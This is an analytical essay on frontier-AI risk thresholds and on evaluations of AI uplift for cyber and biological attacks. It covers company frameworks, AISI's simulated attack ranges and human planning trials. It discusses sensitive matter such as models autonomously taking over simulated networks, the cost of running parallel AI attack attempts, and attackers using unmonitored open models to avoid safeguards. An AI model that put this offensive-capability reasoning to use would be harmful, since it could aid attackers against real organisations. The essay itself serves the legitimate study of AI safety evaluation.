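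A model that fails to automate an attack could still make a human hacker far more effective. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about OpenAI's main safety policy, raised this objection to an earlier threshold that required automation. The May 2026 wording partly addresses the objection. The tier now covers substantial uplift that removes bottlenecks for small organizations, "including by" automation, so other kinds of help can count.

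Studies and company thresholds also differ in where they start and end the chain of steps in an attack. Amazon gave its participants the type of weapon and the target, so the study did not test whether they could have chosen well. Its nuclear scenario ended once a smuggler had acquired material and taken it abroad, and did not include building a bomb. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires help to "create/obtain and deploy" them, while OpenAI's threshold for novices requires only help to create them. Google's description of the risk covers "development, preparation, and/or execution." A model that was very good at helping with production but no use for delivery could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, and it would fall within Google's description.

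Success on every stage separately does not establish success on the whole chain. Amazon told its graders to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had worked, and to judge the complete plan separately. With stage estimates of that kind, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances for each stage:

*P*(whole attack) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2, if stage 1 worked) × *P*(stage 3, if stages 1 and 2 worked) × …

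If an attack has six stages, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the whole attack has a 26 percent chance. If a model raises each stage to 90 percent, the overall chance doubles to 53 percent, though a tester who looked at only one stage would see a modest gain. But if a model makes five stages certain and the sixth stays at 5 percent, the whole attack still has only a 5 percent chance.

The calculation is less certain when testers report only how many people pass each stage. Suppose 90 percent of participants pass each of six separate tests. If the same tenth fail every time, 90 percent could complete the chain, but if different people fail each test, only 40 percent could. Both figures also depend on a passing result at one stage being good enough for the next. Separate tests often start from clean materials or a correctly configured computer, whereas a real attacker has to continue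 from their own imperfect work.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can also make an attack look harder than it is, because attackers can try again. An attacker with a one-in-five chance at a stage has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Retrying takes little time or effort in much of hacking, but in biology each retry may take weeks and use up supplies, so a stage where the attacker is likely to fail is a more serious obstacle there.

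Amazon's percentages are also all specialists' opinions about what would happen if somebody carried out the plan, and the specialists disagreed. For the biological plans made with the model, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent, while experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6 percent. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which was below their threshold of 4 percent, but the higher one was well above it. The technical experts are better judges of whether the science would work, but the gap is wide enough to treat both numbers as rough.

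An AI agent that can plan a cyber-attack can often also carry it out, so "end-to-end" results from cyber and biological tests are not equivalent. A biological test usually ends with a document, while a cyber test can end with a compromised network on a cyber range.

### How much harm: the meaning of "large-scale"

Companies set very different minimums for the harm they consider. The OpenAI framework of May 2026 covers a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which it still uses, sets a far higher minimum of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. Amazon's scenarios aimed at 100 casualties, which can include the injured. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons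 covers events at least as bad as COVID-19.

NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would count as large-scale under OpenAI's newer floor but falls far below the older one. The range for deaths is even wider. COVID-19 killed an estimated 15 million people in its first two years, 300,000 times OpenAI's floor of 50 deaths.

An attack can reasonably be called large-scale if a single incident kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. OpenAI uses these figures in its newer framework, which it wrote partly to comply with California law, but other figures would also be defensible. Any definition must be clear about whether it covers deaths or casualties, and one incident or a whole campaign.

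The single-incident rule leaves out small attacks that together do great damage. Twenty thousand extortion attacks costing their victims $100,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, though no single incident would come near the floor. Tests of uplift can also miss these attacks. Suppose a criminal succeeds in 2 percent of attempts with or without a model, but can make ten times as many attempts with it. The difference in the chance of success is zero and the ratio is 1, but the damage is ten times greater. For this kind of crime, testers should measure successful attacks per week or the cost per successful attack. The chance of success matters much more for one severe attack, because the attacker may get only one serious attempt.

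### How the thresholds compare

Governments had adopted similarly loose language by May 2024. In the ministerial statement from that month's AI summit in Seoul, they recognized a severe risk in models that could meaningfully assist non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The table shows that wording alongside the three companies' policies.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Stages | Amount of help | Harm |
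|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | Non-state actors | Not stated | Development, production, acquisition or use | "Meaningfully" assist | Severe |
| Anthropic, known weapons, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy | "Significantly help" | Potentially catastrophic |
| Anthropic, new weapons, July 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Best AI models of 2023 | End-to-end | Replaces a scarce specialist | COVID-19 or worse |
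| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats, May 2026 | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | Creation | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| OpenAI, second cyber tier, May 2026 | Small organizations | Not stated | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | "Substantial capability uplift" | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Google, CBRN and cyber misuse, April 2026 | "Low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN (2025 version) | Other public models, when judging a release | Development, preparation and/or execution | Enough for severe harm | Severe |

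Anthropic's list of thresholds doesn't include one for cyber-attacks. This is odd because, as Zhang notes, the company kept its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns. In April 2026, Google added a lower set of "tracked" levels to catch significant risks earlier. These cover CBRN and risks from AI research and misaligned models, but cyber still has only the higher level.

The column for the amount of help is the weakest, because "meaningful", "significant" and "substantial" have no numbers attached. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, and eight got 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds. The reviewers' organization, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's policy, which came third overall. Raising a novice's chance of success from 3 to 9 percent would be significant help in the ordinary sense of the word, but not material help under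 Amazon's rule.

"Significant" is especially ambiguous because in statistics it describes a result that would be unlikely to arise by chance. A rise from 50 to 52 percent is statistically significant with 5,000 people in each group, while a rise from 30 to 50 percent is not with only ten in each. A company could therefore report "no significant uplift" after a small trial in which the model appeared to help a great deal.

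None of the three policies states whether a rise from 3 to 9 percent would count as significant. There are reasons to keep the wording loose. Every test is a substitute for a real attack, and a company with a fixed pass mark might be tempted to stop investigating a model that scored just below it. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, which is probably honest. But a company can admit uncertainty about its tests and still say whether it would regard such a rise as significant.

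The wording of the thresholds also keeps changing. Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programs in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for new weapons that May. In April 2026 its example of a worrying attacker was a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing, but by July the threshold referred to a well-resourced one. A model below the threshold in April and another below it in July may therefore not have met the same standard.

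## Tests of large-scale cyber-attack

Company thresholds for cyber risk describe whole operations, but for years testers could measure only parts of an operation because models failed at anything longer. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the institute began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It moved on to security puzzles and then to simulated attacks on entire networks. By December 2026, two models had solved its hardest simulated network the first time the institute used it.

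### From puzzles to simulated networks

AISI tests models on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model looks for a hidden marker. The puzzles have four levels, from tasks for a technical person with no security training to tasks for experts. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed such puzzles 73 percent of the time.

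Puzzles are good for comparing models over several years. AISI can run each model five or ten times, and its results on the easier levels go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2022.

Puzzle tests are much weaker evidence about attacks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's methods, criticized the usual puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, adds that a model may be good at writing code and analyzing a network, yet fail when it has to do such tasks in sequence, choose between branches or fix its own errors. Irregular concludes that testers who use only isolated tasks underestimate the risk. Such tests seem more likely to overestimate it, because a model that can do the separate tasks but can't combine them will look more dangerous than it is.

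Puzzle scores are also hard to interpret, because a result such as "73 percent of expert-level tasks" means little to somebody who hasn't seen the tasks. Testers can make the scores easier to understand by converting them into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. But a time horizon still comes from self-contained tasks. Testers need a cyber range to find out whether a model can keep going for dozens of steps, relying on its own earlier work.

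### How to calculate a time horizon

Testers start with a set of tasks and the time each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. AISI then runs a model on every task and works out how long a task can be before the model's chance of success drops below 80 percent.

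METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models do long software tasks, popularized a way of doing this with a logistic curve. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a forum post, applied the same method to hacking. One way to write the curve is:

*P* / (1 − *P*) = (*h* / *t*)ᵏ

Here *P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert *t* minutes, and *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent *k* measures how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. The tester chooses the *h* and *k* that best fit the model's successes and failures.

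If *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1, the model has even odds of completing a one-hour task, two-to-one odds (67 percent) on a half-hour task, and four-to-one odds (80 percent) on a 15-minute task. Its time horizon is therefore an hour at 50 percent reliability but only 15 minutes at 80 percent. If *k* were 2, the 80 percent horizon would be 30 minutes. Reports of the same model's time horizon can differ by a factor of two or four just because the writers chose different success rates.

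AISI's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI estimates that the model would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. An attacker who can easily retry might care more about tasks that the model completes one time in ten, which could take an expert much longer.

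The curve is reliable only if the tasks cover a wide enough range of difficulty. The forum post combined five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take a person less than a minute to puzzles that take hours. Without some tasks that the model nearly always completes and others that it nearly always fails, testers can't tell where its performance starts to drop. AISI ran into this problem in 2026.

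### Eight months, then 4.7 months, then off the chart

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, when "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The newer rate would multiply the time horizon by 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 at the earlier rate.

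If *d* is the doubling time in months, a horizon that starts at 16 minutes will reach 16 × 2^(*m*/*d*) minutes after *m* months:

| Time from start | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 1 year | 45 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 2 years | 2 hours 8 minutes | About 9 hours |

This is only an illustration, because AISI fits its curve to a series of leading models, and any one model may fall above or below it. AISI says the curve is not a prediction.

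The projection proved too low within months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, a little over six months later. The projected horizon would have grown in that time from 16 minutes to about 28 minutes at the slower rate, or 40 minutes at the faster one. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and each of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the remaining one once AISI removed the limit on computing.

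These results put both models well above the February trend, but testers can't calculate a new doubling time from them because AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. A model that completes every task might have a horizon of 15 hours or 150, and testers couldn't tell which from these tasks. AISI therefore gives both models very wide upper error bars and says the results could be an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

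The 4.7-month figure is fairly solid. When AISI left out any single model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement is reassuring, but the two results aren't fully independent, because the groups tested many of the same models and a model that is good at software is usually good at hacking too.

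AISI's results are less reliable for its six longest tasks, because it has only a few human timings for them and different experts could be much faster or slower. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task, which makes results comparable across years but understates what recent models can do. None of the tasks has a defender. Even a perfectly measured horizon of a week would mean only that the model can do a week of an expert's work on self-contained problems, and it would still be unclear how much of a real attack that covers.

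### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built two ranges to test models on longer sequences of steps. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial system in seven steps. In its paper on the ranges, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none finished either range.

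Counting completed steps lets testers see progress before any model reaches the end. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest of the seven models, averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. The steps differ in difficulty, and a model may get stuck at one hard step and never reach several easy ones after it, so completing half the steps isn't the same as carrying out half an attack. The comparison with older models is also a little uneven, because AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 up to 10 million tokens per run and Opus 4.6 up to 100 million.

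In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

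Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would succeed three or fewer times in ten about 17 percent of the time, and six or more times about 38 percent of the time. So the two versions of Mythos Preview could have been equally good at The Last Ones. Completing Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of improvement, because no model had done so before.

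Both ranges were easy targets. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. No one monitors them, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Ghanem had described a plan for ranges with defensive tools in his talk 14 months before the Mythos Preview results, but these two had none. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American policy institute RAND, similarly argues that tests need active defenders as well as vulnerable systems.

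Other testers found models much less dependable. *AgentCyberRange*, from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, is an open set of ranges that includes some automated defenses. The models that *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covered in June completed a fair share of the tasks, including work on real software flaws, but their results varied widely from run to run. They also struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in and left warning signs when defenses were present. This suggests that AISI's results on The Last Ones depended partly on how forgiving the range was. The June results are less useful as a guide to December's models, which are considerably stronger.

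### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It spent five months on the design, construction and security, with help from the American firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its ordinary business systems, administration and research separate. AISI gave the model the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems, with no further guidance.

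The most important change in Zero Energy was that AISI did not plant a way in, so nobody knew beforehand whether a solution existed. In The Last Ones, the designers had left a weak route on purpose, so a solution was certain to exist and probably resembled the sort of flaw that puzzle designers like. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results for three OpenAI models. The medians below come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

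| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

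The five hours in that headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Some reports also compare the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to make it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

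GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on this particular network. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, an easier network.

AISI also noted that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This is relevant to the argument that models only repeat what is already on the internet, because a model that recombines published methods is most dangerous to badly maintained networks, while one that can do original research is also a threat to organizations that follow the standard advice. AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6.2 Astra its top cyber risk rating,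 "Critical".

### Was the jump as sudden as it looks?

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra solved every run that it finished. Part of this sudden jump comes from the scoring, because a range with a single final goal gives no credit for completing most of the attack. If an attack needs 20 steps, a model that completes each step with 90 percent reliability will finish the attack only 12 percent of the time, while a model with 99 percent reliability will finish it 82 percent of the time. Models can also recover from mistakes, so this calculation is simplified, but steady improvement on individual steps can still cause an abrupt rise in the share of attacks completed.

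Irregular tested the same two models on different tasks and found a large but less dramatic improvement. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on its connected scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular also has a set of challenges in which the model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
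|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels aren't a good guide to how hard a challenge is for models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. The top category is still informative, because neither model solved any challenge in it. In September or October 2026, a tester could have called GPT-5.6 Sol incapable based on Zero Energy or partly capable based on Irregular's tests. The second description would have been the better warning of what came next. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts.

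### A head start and no defenders

AISI misconfigured Zero Energy, which is probably the most important limit on the result. From the start, the models could reach internal systems that they should have had to work their way toward. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began with a foothold in the network. Models also start with a foothold in The Last Ones. The two ranges therefore provide good evidence that models can take over a network from a foothold, but very little evidence about whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

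The result still matters because real attackers often get a foothold through a stolen password or an employee's mistake, and some criminals sell such access to others. But AISI's test doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company from the internet.

Zero Energy also had no security team. Automated protection ran on the simulated machines, but no person or AI system was there to investigate an alert, disconnect a computer or reset a password. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a real team that was monitoring for attacks a fair amount of time to notice something. AISI did not measure whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have avoided attention or adapted after a defender pushed it out.

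Zorz lists some smaller concessions. AISI turned off one standard set of Windows protections because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Many real companies are further behind on updates, though a company as careful as the fictional one probably would not be.

The effect of the network's size on the test's difficulty is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, and it has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A model has less to search in a small network, but also fewer mistakes to exploit. On balance, the test was probably harder than attacking an average company of the same size, because many real intrusions begin with people or neglected systems. The same conclusion would not apply to a large company with good monitoring.

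AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models for its tests, so the results measure the models' capability rather than the help a member of the public could get from them. OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier security requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

Other limits of the test may have made the models look less capable than they are. They had no internet access and no human to steer them, and AISI thinks better software around the model, a bigger budget or a skilled operator could all improve the results. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling." That is fair for the model's ability in general, but the models had a head start and faced no defenders, so a model that succeeds on Zero Energy might still fail on a real network with the same design. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on the range, so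 the results can't show whether OpenAI is ahead.

### Many attempts at once

A human team spends days or weeks breaking into a network and, unlike a model, can't attack a hundred networks at once. At $168 per run, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. If an attacker could run them all in parallel, half would finish in about 15 hours.

Success against real targets would be much lower than 12 in 12. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, the cost of each success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

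- At 100 percent, each success costs $168.
- At 1 percent, it costs $16,800.
- At 0.1 percent, it costs $168,000.

A criminal who extorts $100,000 from each victim would make money at a success rate of 1 percent and lose money at 0.1 percent. An attack can therefore be profitable even when the model nearly always fails, which is the strongest reason to connect results on one simulated network with large-scale harm. Tests on a simulated network where the model always succeeds can't establish which of those rates is realistic.

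Costs could also fall after the first break-in. RAND's researchers saw one model use progress that another had already made in the same system, which saved time and money. A victim who doesn't fully clean up after an incident might therefore be cheaper to attack again.

Autonomy also changes who could attempt an attack. Zero Energy is not an uplift study, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But a novice working alone would have had almost no chance on that network, while the models needed only an objective. If a novice could obtain such a model without its safeguards and set it up, a human trial would hardly be needed to show that uplift is large for the part of an attack that the range covers.

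Calculations of an attacker's chance of success over many attempts have a weakness, because they treat the attempts as independent. A failed run in a simulation has no effect on the next, but in a real attack, one victim who notices can warn the others, a software company can fix the vulnerability for everybody, and an AI developer can close the attacker's account. Large-scale attackers therefore have to be very hard to detect or act very fast. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of going unnoticed is 37 percent over a hundred attempts and about 0.004 percent over a thousand.

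Attackers can avoid one of these problems by using a model that nobody monitors. The NCSC warned in a post that attackers already use cheap open models and illegally resold access, as reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AISI has published no Zero Energy results for open-weight models. Such a test would be useful because safeguards on closed models can delay attackers only until roughly the time an open-weight model can solve the range.

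### From one network to a large-scale attack

If a large-scale attack is one that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses, taking complete control of a single company's network usually falls well short. An attacker could reach that scale by attacking thousands of ordinary organizations, where low cost matters, or by attacking a single target that many others depend on, such as a power company or a supplier whose software is widely used. NotPetya spread automatically from one organization to the next, so the attackers did not have to break into each victim separately.

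No published range measures how far an attack would spread or how much damage it would do. AISI's ranges each contain one organization, so an attack cannot spread to others. They also stop when the model gains control. On a single network, it is probably a short step from control to damage, because an administrator can delete or lock almost anything. How bad the damage would be depends on whether the victim has working backups, how long recovery takes and who relies on the service in the meantime. A range that ends at takeover cannot measure these factors.

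Testers are even further from measuring physical damage. Cooling Tower is the closest published test, and a version of Mythos Preview completed it three times in ten, but it is a simulation with no defenders. Real industrial sites often have safety equipment that works separately from the main computers, and operators who can step in by hand. Success on Cooling Tower shows that a model can reach and interfere with a simulated industrial system, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model could wreck a power station or keep a city without electricity for a week.

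Evidence on evasion is limited. Irregular's set of 22 short challenges tests evasion among other skills, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the challenges at least once. The models in *AgentCyberRange* left warning signs when they faced defenses. Neither result involves people who are trying to catch an intruder and can change their approach when something looks wrong. Live defenders could greatly affect a model's success rate, and even a rough estimate of that effect would be more useful than another perfect score on an unwatched network.

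Testers could build most of what is missing. They could link several simulated companies through a shared supplier, pay a professional team to defend them, and record how many companies the model disrupts, how soon the defenders notice and how long the repairs take. In April, AISI said it would add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, but Zero Energy has only the automated part of that. Such a range would be expensive, and having people defend it for 15 hours at a time would rule out dozens of repetitions, but it would be safe because every victim would be simulated.

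## Tests of biological attack planning

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, so attack planning is tested only on paper. People or models write down what they would do, and experts judge whether it would work. Trials of 2023 models found no clear benefit from AI. Some later trials have found large benefits, while others, including two from the second half of 2026, have found little or none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in trial design.

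### Grading a plan that nobody carries out

Testers usually start with a scenario that gives the attacker's background, budget and goal. They divide the attack into broad stages, such as acquisition, production, preparation for use, release and avoiding the police. Participants, some with an AI model and some without, then have a few hours or days to write plans, and specialists score the plans against a rubric.

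The rubric has to stay confidential because a list of everything a good plan must contain would help an attacker. For the trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the experts left several key items out of the rubric in case the document became a hazard. This was sensible, but a plan could therefore get full marks and still lack something essential.

A points total can overstate how well a plan would work, because it gives credit for each correct part even though a single mistake can make an attack fail. For example, a plan that gets 14 of 18 essential steps right would score 78 percent but still not work. Some testers therefore count "critical failures", errors that would each ruin the procedure. Others ask experts to estimate the probability that the plan would succeed.

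In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist operations grade each plan. They brought in another expert when scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. Most other trials have been much smaller, with less published detail about their grading.

### RAND and OpenAI, early 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of three people play attackers. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts then graded how viable the plans were. The groups' results did not differ by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.64), and RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the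 risk" of an attack.

The *p* value means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in about 64 percent of such experiments. The result is compatible with no effect and also with some effects that would worry a government.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, reported a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks from different stages of an attack, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said the effect was too small to be conclusive.

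The experts gained more than the students, contrary to the common assumption that only novices need help from a model, but with groups of 50 the difference could easily be due to chance. The experts' gain would have fallen just short of the threshold Amazon later set, a tenth of the scale. With a slightly lower threshold, the verdict would have depended on the statistical test.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

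A small trial can miss a large effect. Suppose RAND's 15 teams had been split as evenly as possible between a group with AI models and a group with only the internet, and that the models improved plans by half a standard deviation. That improvement would move a typical team from the middle of the internet-only group to above about 69 percent of it. A trial of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in seven. It would have an 80 percent chance of doing so only if the improvement were about three times as large, which would put a typical AI-assisted team above roughly 93 percent of the internet-only teams.

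Testers who want to show that a model gives little help need a narrow confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A result that isn't statistically significant may still leave a large effect possible. On a ten-point scale, an interval from half a point worse to half a point better rules out a large effect, but an interval from two points worse to four points better rules out very little, even though neither result is significant.

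OpenAI also corrected for the number of comparisons it made. A tester who checks twenty outcomes will probably find one "significant" result by luck, so the usual correction requires stronger evidence for each. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss real effects. Scientists often accept that trade-off because a false discovery wastes other people's time. In a test for help with mass killing, a missed effect could be far worse than a false alarm, so I would expect testers to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real effects, but they mostly don't.

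*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post about the study, reports that RAND's researchers acknowledged their results were sensitive to who was on each team and wanted future tests to use more people and more models. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) argued that neither trial was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to better research. That seems right. The two trials were decent evidence that the models of 2023 didn't turn ordinary people into competent planners, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

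### Knowledge tests: models pass the experts

By 2025, models were beating specialists on written questions. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed about 6 percent of the time with four statements and 0.1 percent with ten, so a score of 50 percent is much more impressive than it would be on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

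Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. The best model at the time of publication outperformed 94 percent of them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 57.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 48.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Open-weight models aren't far behind. On the text-only questions from a newer version of the test, Reflection AI measured 52 percent for its own model, Beam, and 56.4 percent for GLM-5.2, compared with 21.1 percent for experts.

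The experts' low scores may partly reflect the test conditions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe expert baselines in which people had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask a colleague. A working virologist with a failed experiment would take longer and ask colleagues for help. The test is good evidence that models know a lot of practical virology, but it doesn't show that they would outperform experts working under normal conditions.

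The expert score is also no longer very useful as a warning threshold. Anthropic considered the test saturated by May 2025, because even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts. Models can still improve on the test, but nobody has established whether or how much an increase from 50 to 60 percent would help an attacker.

Open-ended questions are closer to planning because the model has to produce its own answer rather than choose from a list of statements. AISI uses open-ended questions, and models were ahead of researchers with doctorates on its tests by December 2025. World-Class Biology, another open-ended set, has 96 questions about research scenarios. Biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14 percent on it, while Beam scored 37.9 percent and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 47.9 percent. Three AI models graded the answers by majority vote, using experts' rubrics,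 so the scores depend partly on how well models can grade each other's answers.

### Anthropic's planning trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. It evidently didn't count OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, perhaps because OpenAI had newer models by then.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report published with the model in May 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

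| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± figures are. If they are standard deviations or 95 percent confidence intervals, the gain with Opus 4 is very unlikely to be luck. If they are standard errors, it is borderline. The gain with Sonnet 4 is less certain, and could easily be chance if the figures are standard errors. The ratios are less precise than their two decimal places imply, because their denominator, the internet-only group's average, is small and uncertain. The ratio for Opus 4 would be about 5 if that group's true average were 12 percent, the bottom of its range, and 1.7 if it were 38 percent, the top.

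Anthropic had set limits for the ratio, considering 2.8 or less acceptable and 5 or more a significant additional risk. But because the internet-only group scored 25 percent, even perfect scores in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the difference could be at most 0.75. The trial therefore could not have shown a significant additional risk by these limits, however good the model was. To its credit, Anthropic didn't treat the actual ratio of 2.53 as a pass. It said the result was close enough to the lower limit that it couldn't rule out the danger.

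Every participant's plan, including those written with Opus 4, also contained critical failures. The trial is good evidence that the model made plans much better, but it does not show that they were good enough to work.

By April 2026, Anthropic was testing people with far more training. For Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. They had 16 hours. The rubric listed 18 possible critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 failures notable.

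The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs, so the biologists' training added no visible benefit on this task.

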